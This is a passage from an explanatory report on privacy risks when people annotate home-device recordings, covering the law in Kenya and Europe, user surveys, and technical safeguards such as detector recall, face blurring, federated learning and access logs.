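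Bystanders can sometimes sue when buyers can't. Many American terms of service send disputes to private arbitration and forbid customers to join a class action. The company can also defend the claim itself by arguing that buyers accepted a document that mentions data use. Neither argument works well against a guest, who has accepted nothing. In 2021, a federal appeals court let children continue a suit over Alexa recordings because they weren't bound by the arbitration agreement their parents had accepted. Courts may still hold a relative who benefited from the account to its terms. Bystanders also still have difficulty proving that a recording exists, as in the case over Meta's glasses.

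### The law where the annotators work

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR in many ways. It requires a lawful ground for using personal data and a written contract between the company that decides how the data is used and the company that processes it on its behalf. The Act applies to companies established in Kenya that process data there, wherever the people in the recordings live, so a couple filmed in Texas can have rights against Sama under Kenyan law.

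The Act is harder to apply to Meta. It covers a company established elsewhere when that company processes data about people located in Kenya, and most of the people in the glasses footage presumably weren't. The regulator might therefore have clear authority over the vendor, which followed instructions, but much less over Meta, which chose the pictures.

The penalties are also small. The Act limits administrative fines to five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR's upper limit for serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's regulator can also order a company to change its practices, which would probably worry a vendor more than the fine.

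South Africa's Information Regulator met Meta in September 2026 over its camera glasses and says no single law regulates such glasses (van Rooyen, 2026, *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*).

### What users and bystanders understand

For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers and asked them about recordings from their own accounts. Almost half did not know that the company kept their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any.

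Permanent storage is easier to understand than human review, and customers could see evidence of it in their own accounts. They had no such evidence of reviewers in Boston or Bucharest. Probably no more of them knew about the reviewers than about the storage, although this can't be confirmed from the survey.

The owners did not consider their own recordings especially sensitive, but they were more protective of recordings of children and guests. They strongly opposed third parties using their data. So an owner who isn't bothered by a recording of a weather request may still object to a vendor listening to their child.

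Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, studied 17 smart speaker users through diaries and home interviews and interviewed 17 people who had chosen not to own one. The users had few privacy worries, but their explanations showed that they did not fully understand the risks. Some non-users avoided the devices because they distrusted the companies. The most worried people tend not to buy the product, so those who accept the terms are a poor guide to what their guests would accept.

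On cameras, *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people in cafés after someone nearby had worn a mock-up of the glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Participants were interested in being asked for permission, and whether they minded being recorded depended partly on what they were doing at the time. The study is small and old, and people would probably mind more at home, where they do more private things, such as undressing.

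The Roomba testers fit this pattern. MIT Technology Review found that those who understood the labelling mostly did so because they already knew how companies train AI, not because iRobot had explained it.

### How well the defence of present terms holds up

Companies can make a reasonable case for their terms. They told customers that they used recordings to improve the product, and a notice that explained every step would be so long that even fewer people would read it. Somebody has to check the recordings, because a speaker that mishears a request for an ambulance or a robot that drives over a cable can hurt people. The EDPB accepts that training AI systems "necessarily" requires human intervention.

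The argument about length is the weakest part, because a company can disclose the practice in a sentence that takes about two seconds to read, such as "People may watch some of your videos to train our software." Ring included a similar statement in the document it gave to employees' friends and families.

The need for review is real, but it doesn't follow that companies need access to everyone's recordings. Google said its reviewers heard about 0.2% of clips. If only 2% of users opted in, and they used the Assistant as much as everyone else, they would supply ten times as many clips as the reviewers needed:

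2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

The people who opt in might include too few older people or speakers with strong accents, and the product could then work worse for those groups. A company can correct some of this by recruiting and paying more people from them. Opt-in is a bigger problem for a robot maker looking for recordings of rare accidents. Apple and Google both moved to opt-in review in 2019 and continued to sell voice assistants, so the change can't have ruined those products.

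Investigating a fault is different from collecting training data. A customer who asks why their robot fell down the stairs expects somebody to watch the video, and the company can ask for permission then.

### One person's consent for a whole household

Better notices would not answer the objection that the buyer can't consent for everybody else. Suppose that four adults share a flat and that each has an 80% chance of being willing to let annotators see recordings of them. If the buyer is willing, the chance that the other three are too is:

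0.8³ ≈ 51%

People who live together tend to have similar views, so the true figure would probably be higher. But even where a large majority of people are willing, the buyer's agreement doesn't reliably show that everyone in the household agrees.

The fact that people record each other at home all the time would be a poor defence of a company's use of those recordings. It does justify a family's own video, since parents film birthday parties without asking every guest to sign a form and can lawfully consent for their young children. But a guest who accepts being filmed by a friend has no reason to expect workers at an annotation vendor to watch the video.

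Meeting the objection doesn't require every visitor to agree first, because the speaker can answer a visitor's question without the maker keeping the clip. The EDPB takes roughly this position, saying companies should process the data of people without an account only to carry out their requests. This answers the stronger reply to the objection, which is that nobody could own a smart speaker if every visitor had to agree first.

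That rule is hard to follow because the maker has to know who is speaking. Software can recognise the registered user's voice, but only by comparing it with the voices of other people in the room. The EDPB warns that this subjects visitors to biometric processing without their knowledge. European law treats such processing as more sensitive than ordinary recording. The EDPB suggests that the device analyse voices only when the user starts the process, for example by saying "identification". That works for someone accessing their bank account by voice, but it doesn't help the maker remove a guest's voice from the background of somebody else's request.

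## Ways to limit what annotators see

Device makers can keep recordings, or the private parts of them, away from annotators. This protects everybody in the home, including guests who never saw a consent form and so can't be protected by one.

### Collecting less

A maker can often do without most of its pictures. By the formula for the effective number of pictures, 1,000 pictures from each of 100 homes carry about as much information as 990 independent ones when ρ is 0.1. With only 100 pictures from each home, the figure is still:

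100 × 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917

The maker would collect 90% fewer pictures and lose about 7% of the information. It would lose much more if it wanted pictures of rare events, such as somebody spilling a drink, because the robot has to be recording when they happen.

Lower resolution is another option. Suppose a vacuum's camera sees a strip two metres wide at a distance of one metre. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a face is about 96 pixels wide and a thin charging cable about three. In a picture 160 pixels wide, the face is only 12 pixels wide, which makes a stranger hard to recognise, but the cable, now less than half a pixel wide, disappears. So low resolution suits a robot that only has to find walls and doorways.

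Most participants in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) were uncomfortable with robots storing clear images of private information. They preferred a camera that captures low-resolution pictures to software that degrades clear ones afterwards. This is sensible because nobody can leak detail that the camera never recorded. Blocked zones such as 1X's offer the same protection only if they stop the camera from recording the room, not just the robot from entering it.

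### Processing on the device

A robot that interprets its pictures on board may still send a map or a list of objects to a server. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, compared three kinds of map in 120 simulated household scenes. The robot navigated equally well with all three, but software could match a slightly altered copy of a map to the right scene 53% of the time with one kind and 97% with another. The test shows that maps are distinctive, but it didn't use new maps made on another day, so it doesn't show that a company could recognise a real home months later.

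Devices can sometimes send less detail with almost no loss in performance. For example, a server can direct a robot to a shelf without receiving data that shows the robot is fetching medicine. When the researchers' robot had to find an object, they replaced the object's name with a region of the room. The score for guessing what the robot was looking for fell from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

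Filtering video on the device takes a lot of computing power. Meta's *EgoBlur*, which finds faces and number plates in video from head-worn cameras, needs about 21 milliseconds per frame on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. At 30 frames a second, a minute of video would take about 38 seconds with a graphics processor and 45 minutes without one. A device could do this overnight while it charges, or use a smaller model that makes more mistakes. Live filtering is possible on some robots. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a system that hides chosen objects while the robot moves, with an average success ratio of 0.97.

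### Federated learning and differential privacy

In federated learning, the recordings stay on the devices and the maker sends the model to them. Each robot trains its copy on its own pictures for a short time and returns only the changes to the weights. A server averages these changes, giving more influence to robots with more examples:

new weights = old weights + sum over all robots of (nₖ ÷ n) × changeₖ

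Here nₖ is the number of examples on robot k, and n is the total. The maker sends out the new model and repeats the process.

In federated learning, each robot trains the model on its own pictures and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, so no annotator sees the pictures. Training still requires labels, however. A phone keyboard gets them from the user, who types the next word, but a vacuum's photograph of a sock comes without a label. The vacuum can collect a few labels itself, for example when its wheels jam on something that looked safe, and owners could name objects in the app. The maker still needs other labelled pictures, such as ones taken in the homes of paid volunteers. The changes that robots send back can also reveal something about the pictures they were computed from.

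Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one household from the finished model. Suppose a maker adds random noise during training, and imagine training the model both with and without one household's recordings. The training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

P(model in S, with the household) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without it)

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 1.11 times as likely in one case as in the other, so someone studying the model can hardly tell whether the household took part.

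Differentially private training caps each household's influence on the model's weights before adding noise. A strict privacy guarantee therefore conflicts with the main reason for recording in many homes, which is to capture differences between them. If only one household keeps a pasta machine on the floor, the model can't learn much from it.

Differential privacy in training limits what the trained model can reveal about any one home, but it doesn't limit what annotators see when they label the training data. A company can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while contract workers look at photographs of its customers' bathrooms. It could instead add noise to each picture before annotators see it, but a comparable guarantee would require pictures from any two homes to look nearly alike, leaving annotators nothing to label.

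### Detecting and deleting pictures of people

Even a very good filter lets many pictures through when the collection is large. The following example uses invented rates and a collection the size of the one iRobot shared. If 2% of 2,000,000 images show a person, there are 40,000 such images. A detector that finds 98% of them deletes 39,200 and passes the other 800 to annotators. Engineers call the share that it finds its recall:

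images passed = 2,000,000 × 0.02 × (1 − recall)

| Recall | Images of people that reach annotators |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 |
| 98% | 800 |
| 99.5% | 200 |
| 99.9% | 40 |

Engineers can raise recall by having the software delete every picture that shows anything remotely like a person, but it then deletes more pictures of coats and dolls. If it wrongly removed 5% of the pictures with nobody in them, the maker would lose 98,000 pictures. A maker with a large collection can do without that many, unless they include most of its pictures of something the robot has to recognise, such as clothes on the floor.

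A detector with an average recall of 98% can also do much worse on difficult pictures. Suppose it finds the people in 99.5% of 36,000 easy pictures but in only 84.5% of 4,000 difficult ones. It misses 180 easy pictures and 620 difficult ones, again 800 in total. If the maker then collects more pictures at night and 12,000 of the 40,000 are difficult, the same detector misses 2,000.

Dim light, odd angles and partial views make people harder for the filter to detect. In dim light, camera noise hides outlines. A camera a few centimetres above the floor captures mostly a person's ankles, while detectors have usually learned from photographs taken at standing height. Somebody half under a blanket may show neither head nor shoulders. These conditions are common in bedrooms and bathrooms, so the pictures the filter misses may be more private than the ones it catches.

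Tests outside homes suggest how large the effect can be:

- In low light, a detector using an ordinary camera found 38% of people, and 3% of those who appeared small in the picture, according to *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026).
- In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a detector found 43% and 26% of pedestrians in two views from above. In a third view, from almost directly overhead, it found 9%, though the researchers tried only six frames.
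- *Wake Vision* (2024) tested small models meant for cheap devices. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.91 for people who filled most of the picture and 0.59 for people far away.

Those percentages don't apply directly to living rooms, but there is also some evidence from a home robot. *Omobot* (Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that looks for people who have fallen, using a camera 15 cm above the floor. When the researchers transformed its pictures to resemble the view from 1.5 metres, accuracy improved by 6% with a small model and 12% with a large one.

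A maker's own tests may miss a detector's failures in the dark. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) examined a person detector that seemed to work equally well at every light level in a set of real photographs, but fewer than 100 of the roughly 9,650 people in the set were in very dark areas. When the researchers artificially darkened 500 well-lit examples, the detection score fell from 30% to 10% or less, and the detector found nobody in the darkest versions.

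Deleting every picture of a person also removes data that helps robots work near people. *HABIT* (2026) is a collection of recordings in which robot arms and people do tasks side by side. In a packing task, robots trained on recordings without people collided with their human partner much more often than robots trained on HABIT. But the people in HABIT were about ten employees who had signed consent forms, so a maker can get at least some of this data without using pictures of its customers.

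### Blurring faces and replacing bodies

Blurring faces leaves the rest of the person visible, and a robot may learn just as well from the blurred video. *HABIT* compared a robot model trained on the original videos with the same model trained on versions with blurred faces. Over six tasks, with 20 attempts per task for each version, the model succeeded 91 times with the originals and 95 times with the blurred videos, a difference small enough to be chance. The robot needed to see where people's arms were, and blurring a face doesn't hide that.

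Finding faces in video is harder than blurring them. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 hours of video filmed by workers wearing a camera hat. An off-the-shelf detector found only 25.1% of the faces in the team's test, because the camera films many faces from above or at the distorted edge of the picture. A detector trained on the team's own footage found 77.3% of the faces, but only 51.1% of the smallest ones. The blurring in the released video should cover a larger share, because the software follows each face from frame to frame and fills in gaps.

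Hughes and colleagues could have found 87.7% of faces by accepting 0.2 false alarms per frame instead of 0.05. At 30 frames a second, that means six wrongly blurred patches a second instead of 1.5. They chose the stricter setting because the patches often cover the hands that the robot is supposed to learn from. Makers of self-driving cars can tolerate more false alarms. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) ranks methods by the share of faces and number plates they protect, and treats a wrong blur as the loss of a few pixels.

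People also had to look at faces to train the better detector, drawing boxes around them in about 1,000 hours of footage so that the software could hide the faces in the rest. A maker of home devices would likewise need people to look at faces to train a filter, and the Sama workers' reports of visible faces show that annotators can still see some after a filter has been trained.

Hiding the face does little to stop software from recognising the rest of the person. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) gave recognition software pictures of a person from the start of an original clip. The software had to identify the same clip among about 50, using anonymised pictures taken near the end of each. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

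| What happened to the people in the video | Right clip found, ordinary video | Right clip found, museum video from camera glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 29.4% |
| New face | 97.5% | 29.4% |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7% | 23.7% |
| Whole person replaced by a generated one | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6.1% | 9.2% |

The test exaggerates the risk in one way, because people wore the same clothes at the start and end of a clip. An annotator who has never met the household also can't compare thousands of clips as software does. The danger is greater after a leak, when a neighbour or relative may recognise a body or a sofa in the picture without seeing the face.

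The methods that protect people best damage the data most. Covering people in grey left a detector able to find only 8% of them in the ordinary video. Replacing them with generated people left most of them detectable, but their poses matched the originals much less closely than when only the face changed (0.535 against 0.913, where 1 is a perfect match). Either method would be adequate for labelling furniture, but not for teaching a robot how a person hands over a cup.

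People who film their own chores can be recognisable even though the camera never shows their faces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoPrivacy*, trained software to match first-person videos filmed by the same wearer. Its first choice was right 81% of the time, and 72% of the time in a separate collection that participants had filmed in their homes. The best result for finding another video from the same place was 89%. Without this training, the models identified the wearer at most about 5% of the time. Some of the success with home videos may have come from recognising the kitchen instead of the person, but that would still link the videos to the same household.

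Voices pose a similar problem. Changing the pitch, as Meta does, leaves the speaker's accent, rhythm and choice of words unchanged, and if the shift is constant, anyone who works out its size can reverse it. *HABIT* and *RoboCap-10k* avoid the problem by recording no sound, which a maker of voice assistants can't do.

Hiding more than faces makes software somewhat less accurate at interpreting video. *EgoVeil* (2026) hides parts of egocentric videos according to each user's privacy preferences. One model's accuracy in answering questions about the videos fell from 49.3% to 42.7%, and another's from 55.3% to 52.0%. The scores varied so widely that the size of the loss is uncertain. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) removes private information from the numbers that a model computes from a video, instead of from the picture, and reports little loss. That could protect recordings during training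 but not during annotation, because annotators can't label those numbers.

### Cropping, splitting and automatic labelling

If an annotator only has to name an object, the maker can send a crop of it. A square of 200 by 200 pixels from a picture of 1,280 by 960 contains about 3% of the image, so a crop of a sock would usually leave out a person's feet at the edge of the frame. But small crops are harder to interpret, and context pictures like iRobot's can show what the crop removed. Cropping also requires software that has already found the object, so an annotator looking for things the software missed needs the whole picture.

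Splitting a recording among workers limits what each of them can piece together about a household. If 20 people each label 30 seconds of a ten-minute video, none of them sees both the address on a parcel and the medicine in the bathroom cabinet, unless they appear close together. But more people now see some part of the home. Suppose each worker has a 0.1% chance of sharing something they shouldn't. With one worker, the risk of a leak is 0.1%, and with 20 it is:

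1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

Splitting recordings into short clips is more useful for hiding a family's routine than for protecting a single intimate image, which is just as embarrassing in a short clip as in the full recording.

Automatic labelling reduces how much people watch without hiding anything from the model. In *RoboCap-10k*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, and people reviewed them for only 1,000 of the 10,000 hours. But people also cut the footage into episodes, and a second person reviewed every cut. A company that says AI labels its recordings may still employ people to watch them for other tasks. If the labelling model belongs to another company, the device maker may also have to send the recordings to that company.

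### Secure offices and in-house labelling

Having annotators work in an office that bans phones and blocks screenshots makes copying difficult, but they still see everything on the screen, as they did at Sama. The drawbacks are mostly financial, since somebody has to rent and supervise the office, and the maker loses the cheap, flexible labour of people working from home.

In-house labelling reduces the number of companies with access to recordings, and a maker can train and dismiss its own staff directly. However, the maker loses a vendor's flexible workforce, and employees can misuse recordings too, as one did at Ring. The maker is more clearly responsible for what its own employees do, but it still has to restrict which recordings each of them can open.

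### Why confidentiality agreements failed

The workers who shared the Roomba pictures broke a non-disclosure agreement, according to Futurism. Such an agreement can deter people only if they expect someone to notice a breach and act on it. iRobot's staff were unlikely to see posts in private groups, and suing a person in Venezuela who earned a few cents per task would have cost far more than it could recover.

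The agreement also left workers without help when they didn't recognise an object. A vendor could run its own help channel, show only the relevant crop there and delete the crop once the question is answered. The channel would need a moderator, since Alexa reviewers also shared funny clips in theirs.

### What logs and audits can show

*HABIT* describes fairly strict access controls for its own data. Staff get only the access their work requires and log in with a second factor. The storage system keeps a log of who opened which recording and when, and the team reviews permissions every quarter. When somebody changes jobs, their access ends immediately. The names and consent forms of the people filmed are stored separately, and only the lead researcher can open them.

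With such a log, a maker can look for behaviour that doesn't fit the job, such as returning several times to a picture that needs no labels. The maker can also tell a household how many people opened its recordings, which none of the companies in the earlier cases seems to have done. But the log stops being useful once a vendor downloads its own copies, and it doesn't record when someone photographs the screen with a phone. To trace a leak, the maker could add a faint mark to each picture that differs for every annotator. With a mark that survived screenshots, iRobot could have identified whose account the 15 pictures came from.

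Auditors can also check the filters by taking a random sample of the pictures that passed and counting how many show a person. The sample must be large because these errors are rare. In the example with 98% recall, 800 of the 1,960,800 remaining pictures show a person, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about four. A count of four would tell the auditor only that the true total is probably between about 200 and 2,000. Taking more of the sample from night-time pictures and bathrooms would make the check more informative. The auditors would see some private pictures, but letting a few trained people look at a sample is worth it to find out that a filter is failing.

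### Deletion after use

Deleting a recording shortens the time in which someone can misuse it, but the maker can't label it again. Hughes and colleagues release video from all six hat cameras partly so that others can check the labels and produce better ones as methods improve. As a compromise, the maker can delete most recordings after training and keep a small test set from people who have agreed to long storage.

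The *HABIT* team promises to delete every video of a participant who withdraws before publication, including backups and working copies. If a participant withdraws later, the team promises to remove the recordings from the sites it controls within 14 business days, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.
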